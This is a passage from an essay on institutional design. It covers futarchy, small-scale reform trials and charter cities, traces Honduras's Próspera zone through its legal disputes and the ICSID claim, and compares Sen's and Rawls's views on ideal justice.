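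So futarchy is mainly an answer to the charge about knowledge. Officials would still have to measure welfare honestly when people's fortunes depended on the figures, and politicians would have to give up much of their power to introduce it. It does have a few users, including MetaDAO, an organization built around a cryptocurrency, which has used such markets since 2023 to decide on its own proposals. MetaDAO can judge a decision by the price of its token, which is much easier to measure than a nation's welfare.

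### Settling as little as possible

Some writers on institutional design distrust any fixed measure of welfare because its authors tend to build in their own preferences. They would rather learn from a society's members what it should aim for. But existing institutions have shaped what people want, and people don't always report it accurately. Theorists have worked mostly on how to combine preferences, as in Condorcet's example, and much less on where they come from.

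On this view, an institution should be judged by how much people decades later will regret the choice. Nobody can calculate that now, so designers need a measurable substitute, and they must expect it to mislead them if they pursue it too hard. The more widely people's future wants might vary, the less designers should settle today. Constitution writers should therefore rule out only what they are confident is bad, and otherwise try to increase people's ability to pursue whatever goals they turn out to have.

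This is a good argument against a detailed utopia, and it fits the knowledge charge well. But leaving a question open isn't always neutral. The American constitution of 1787 left slavery mostly to the states, which preserved slave owners' options by denying slaves nearly all of theirs. The approach also chooses an aim. It puts the ability to pursue one's goals ahead of equality or salvation, so the designers have already decided against anyone who cares more about those.

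### Trials small enough to fail

Hanson favors small trials, arguing that people have already thought of plausible remedies for most problems and that a small success makes it easier to persuade others to join in. He admits he isn't good at inspiring anyone to go first, but he expects such trials to happen eventually, even by accident.

This is the most direct reply so far to the charge that nobody is in a position to act, because a small group can act without understanding the whole society. In the village with two trading conventions, one person who switched alone would get nothing from most trades. But if five villagers who do four fifths of their trading with one another switch together, they get 4 from each of those trades and nothing from the rest. Their average is 3.2, up from 3 before the switch, and their neighbours can see that they are better off.

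The trial works only because the five mostly deal with each other. A single owner who fitted a filter on the shared lake would learn that it costs $299 a month, but not what would happen if every owner fitted one. To test a whole system of law and taxation, people would need to live largely apart from those outside the trial.

In 2009 the American economist Paul Romer proposed that a poor country set aside empty land for a "charter city" with its own rules, where people could move if they liked the rules. A foreign government might guarantee them. Romer's model was Hong Kong, where Chinese migrants had lived under British administration. Its success had encouraged China to open special zones such as Shenzhen.

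### Próspera

Honduras took up the idea first. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a detailed but hostile history, describes how Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow self-governing regions. Opponents brought more than fifty legal challenges, and in October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law. That December, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed the law. In January 2013 it amended the constitution again, and later that year it passed a similar law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. Romer had left by then, complaining that officials had not kept the project's oversight commission informed.

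The first such zone was Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* (2025) reports that Próspera's founder, the Venezuelan-born fund manager Erick Brimen, and his colleagues raised more than $120 million. Businesses pay an effective tax of 1% of their gross income and residents pay 5%. A company in a regulated industry such as medicine can choose which of 36 countries' regulations to follow, or write its own and submit them for approval. It must buy liability insurance instead of getting permits. Retired judges from Arizona hear cases online.

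Próspera's constitution is as deliberately designed as the one the Philadelphia delegates wrote. According to Brimen in *Honduras Próspera*, residents will eventually elect five of the nine council members, while the company and its partners appoint four. New rules need a two-thirds majority, so the four appointees can block any of them by voting together. Residents will be able to nominate the zone's chief official once there are 1,000 of them and to repeal any rule by direct vote once there are 10,000. In March 2026 the zone had 2,399 registered residents, but only 255 lived there.

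An outside committee was supposed to review most rules. Its members included Hondurans close to President Juan Orlando Hernández and American libertarians and conservatives. Brimen told Bloomberg Law that the committee was still doing its job, but several members said nobody had consulted them in years. Hume would have asked who had an interest in making the committee do its work.

Nobody has to live in Próspera, but its neighbours had no say in whether it was built beside them. About 600 people live in the fishing village of Crawfish Rock, where some first heard of the project from an audio message in a WhatsApp group. Villagers have since quarrelled with the company over groundwater, and some fear losing their land. Others welcome the work. One villager who sold cabinets to the builders said no one else was doing anything for the town. Roatán's mayor complained that the zone used the island's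 roads and rubbish dump without paying local taxes. Romer now says Próspera resembles a gated community and isn't a model for helping a country develop.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. Próspera's designers had expected future governments to act in bad faith and had prepared for it. Changing the law required a two-thirds majority in Congress, which the repeal easily won. But a trade treaty also let foreign investors take Honduras to an international tribunal, and the company claimed nearly $11 billion in lost future returns. That was about a third of the country's yearly output and about ninety times the company's startup funds.

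In 2024 Honduras withdrew from ICSID, the World Bank body that handles such cases, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Brimen's account cites an earlier ruling in the zones' favour but omits this one.

Nasry Asfura took office as president in January 2026 and signed the ICSID convention on 6 March, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). The case had continued in the meantime. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026), dated 6 May, invited outsiders to apply to make submissions. Pineda complains in *Próspera* (2026) that the economic development minister signed an agreement in July recognizing the zone as a go-between with foreign investors.

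But the court's ruling stands. In September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as "legally void". That month the state attorney's office filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and the zone asked for talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). At the end of 2026 Próspera is still operating and the government deals with it, although according to the country's highest court the constitution doesn't allow it.

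The trial's results are hard to interpret. The number of registered businesses more than doubled in a year, to 483, and project leaders told Bloomberg there were a few hundred permanent jobs for Hondurans. Low taxes could have attracted many of those businesses regardless of the other rules, and political hostility may have kept others away.

The $11 billion claim also shows a conflict within the idea of a trial. Investors won't build a city if the next government can close it without compensating them, which is the problem of promises that Acemoglu described. But Popper's method depends on being able to stop a reform that people think has failed. A penalty large enough to reassure investors may be too large for a poor country to pay, which would leave it unable to end the trial.

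These trials already have imitators. El Imparcial's *Un inversionista tecnológico de 47 años quiere convertir el 12% de una* (2026) describes an investor's plan for a private city covering 12% of the Caribbean island of Nevis, which has about 13,000 inhabitants. Such trials can spread because investors like the terms, before anyone knows whether the residents or their neighbours are better off.

### Starting from principles without starting from nothing

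Even Próspera wasn't designed from first principles, if that means taking no existing arrangement as given. Its legal code adapts American model laws, its land registry follows Australian and New Zealand practice, and its approach to land use comes from Houston. Futarchy would need elections, courts and money before anyone could place a bet. But Madison and Hanson did derive the new rules in their schemes from general assumptions about what people want and what they know, while relying on older institutions for the rest.

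Popper used them only as a standard, and Amartya Sen's remark about Everest implies that such a standard needn't include a perfect society. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen adds that a picture of a perfect society wouldn't help people choose between two imperfect ones, just as being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

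Sen doesn't think every comparison has an answer. In his example, three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a serious claim, and reasonable people may never agree on who should get the flute. But they can agree that smashing it would be worse than giving it to any of the children, and Sen thinks many real injustices are as clear as that.

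Rawls thought reformers also needed an ideal to work towards. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he wrote that until someone has identified the ideal, at least in outline, the theory of how to deal with injustice "lacks an objective, an aim". He saw this ideal as a long-term goal that reformers should approach gradually, looking for steps that were morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work.

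An example from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps to separate the two views. Rawls imagined city-states that had always killed their prisoners of war and then agreed by treaty to enslave them instead. He thought this could be an improvement, although slavery is unjust. Sen could agree without describing a just society, since the prisoners would presumably rather live. Rawls's ideal adds a reason to treat the new arrangement as temporary, and to object if the treaty makes slavery harder to abolish later. A reformer can get part of that from the much smaller principle that nobody should own another person, without working out the rest of the constitution.
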